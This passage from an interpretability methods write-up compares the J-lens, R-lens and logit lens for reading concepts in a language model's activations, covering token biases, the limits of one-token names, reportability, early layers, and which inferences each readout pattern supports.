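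It is less clear whether the favored tokens are the frequent ones. In the GPT-2 replication, a version of the J-lens with most of its matrix entries removed showed only filler such as commas and spaces. But in the larger models that the R-lens developers examined, the meaningless tokens in early J-lens readouts included fragments such as "zinho" and "euw", and half of the Chinese word for "awkward". A preference for frequent tokens would not produce these. The favored tokens probably differ from model to model, and a filter for common words would remove only some of them.

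Random error in fitting the lens seems to be a smaller problem, at least for common words. Elie compared two independent fits of the same model on 4,096 common tokens and found a CKA of about 0.997. That result does not cover rare tokens or errors that both fits share. Elie also warns that the matrix depends on the text used for the average.

Researchers could test for these errors by refitting the lens on a different kind of text. They could also subtract each token's average score over many unrelated prompts from its score in each lens. If "spider" then appears at the same layers in both lenses, the original disagreement came from the lenses' biases, not the activation.

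### Concepts without a one-token name

Both lenses end with the same unembedding, so neither can display a concept that no token names. This limit mostly explains why both lenses miss a concept, but it can also make them appear to disagree. For "blackmail", one lens might show "black" and the other a fragment of a related word. A score that counts only one chosen token would differ between the lenses even if both readouts came from the same concept.

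In the earlier swaps, exchanging one number word for another never produced the intended answer at normal strength. Before the swaps, Gurnee and colleagues had measured how strongly each concept was present, using the cosine between the activation and the concept's J-lens vector. The cosine was highest for countries and lowest for number words. The researchers suggest that Claude may compute with small integers outside the J-space, or may represent them along directions that do not match the vectors for the number tokens. Either would produce a low cosine. Not every number was affected, since swapping 21 or 42 did change the results of longer calculations.

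A direction estimated from average activations, without the lens, could help distinguish the two interpretations. If a single direction for "three" changed both the answers to many different questions and the number the model reported, the problem would be in the token vectors. If each kind of calculation needed its own direction, computation outside the J-space would be more likely.

For concepts in general, a simpler test would compare animals that have one-token names with equally familiar animals whose names take several tokens. If linear probes detect both groups equally well but the lenses detect only the first, the lack of a one-token name would be the best explanation for why the lenses miss the second.

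### Content the model cannot report

Even a concept with a good one-token name may be present in a form that neither lens displays. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such content by recording Claude's activations on the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result into its J-space component and the remainder, and injected each into the user's message at equal size. Claude reported the concept nearly as often with the J-space component as with the J-lens vector. It rarely reported the concept with the remainder, even when the injection was several times stronger, and those few reports almost disappeared when the researchers held the concept's J-lens coordinates at their original values.

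In a forum comment on the J-lens paper, Viswanath describes a similar experiment on Llama-70B, which suggests that the remainder can affect a model even when the model does not report it. When content was injected outside the J-space, the model reported no injection, but Viswanath found that the content had a causal effect. Viswanath read the content with a natural language autoencoder, a pair of trained models that turn an activation into a written description and the description back into an activation. A forum comment is limited evidence, but an effect on behavior without a matching report is what this explanation predicts.

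Whether a model can report something also depends on the task, as the line-width test showed, so a researcher should ask for the information in several ways, both before and after the text. "Unreportable" is a reasonable description only if intervening on the concept changes the model's behavior and every request for the concept fails.

### The nearly empty early layers

Up to about L38, the J-lens shows little that a person can interpret in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Either the lens fails there or the model has not yet formed content it could put into words. Gurnee and colleagues call the J-lens an "imperfect tool" that captures the model's workspace only approximately. Their results show where the lens's readouts become coherent, but the content itself may begin earlier.

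Results from the R-lens make the first possibility more likely for the larger open models. At the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, but the J-lens never showed the word at that position. After "Michael Jordan", the R-lens showed "basketball" at layer 4, while the J-lens showed it only at layer 20. In a prompt that briefly mentioned Albert Einstein, "physicists" was among the R-lens's top ten tokens from about layer 6 to layer 17, but the J-lens missed it. Both lenses read the same activations in each comparison, so an activation may contain relevant information even when the J-lens doesn't show it.

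The model also appears to use some of this early content. When the R-lens's developers removed the intermediate concept's direction from only the first half of the layers, accuracy on multi-hop questions fell more with R-lens directions than with J-lens directions in all but two models. The number of bands also depends on the lens. For example, the CKA map of Qwen3.6-27B has two or three blocks with the R-lens and four or five with the J-lens.

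The developers conclude that the idea of an early band without verbalizable content is "clearly false", but the evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Their lens also estimates how the upper layers transform an activation, so "basketball" at layer 4 may mean that the activation identifies Michael Jordan and that later layers usually retrieve his sport. In the two-entry example, the J-lens gave "spider" the highest score when only the clue was present.

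Probes have a similar weakness. The developers trained linear classifiers to distinguish ten concepts of one kind, such as ten athletes, and recorded the first layer where accuracy reached 99%. The R-lens usually found the concept closer to this layer than the J-lens did, and it found landmarks even earlier than the probe did. But a classifier can distinguish athletes by the tokens of their names, before the model has retrieved anything about them. Barez and colleagues warn that although probing studies between 2016 and 2019 cataloged a great deal of information in activations, researchers still need to consider carefully what they can conclude from its presence.

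The experiment with blended countries revealed the transition without a lens, which also suggests a change in Claude itself. It is therefore possible both that the J-lens misses some early content and that the content changes form around the lower edge of the middle band.

Moving early content past the layers in between would help show how much each contributes. Researchers could take the "basketball" component that the R-lens finds at layer 4 and add it at the start of the middle band, in a prompt unrelated to sport. If the model can then report basketball, the middle layers can use the component as it is. If the model can report basketball only when the component is added at layer 4, the layers in between must first convert it. Adding it at layer 4 alone would not distinguish these cases, because every report has to pass through the upper layers.

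### What each pattern of readouts supports

The table below applies when the researcher has compared the concept with an unrelated one of the same kind and corrected for tokens that each lens favors.

| Pattern at one layer and position | Supported inference | Unsupported inference |
|---|---|---|
| Only the J-lens shows the concept | On average over contexts, the activation tends to make the model say the word, now or later | The model has already worked out the concept at this layer, or the layer uses different coordinates from the output |
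| Only the logit lens shows it | The activation has a component along the word's output direction | The model will say or use the word, or the J-lens is faulty |
| Both lenses show it | The readout does not depend on which of the two maps the researcher chose | Two independent methods have confirmed the concept, or the model uses it |
| Neither lens shows it, but a trained probe detects it | The activation contains information from which the probe can predict the concept | The model uses the concept, could report it, or holds it in a form that it can never report |
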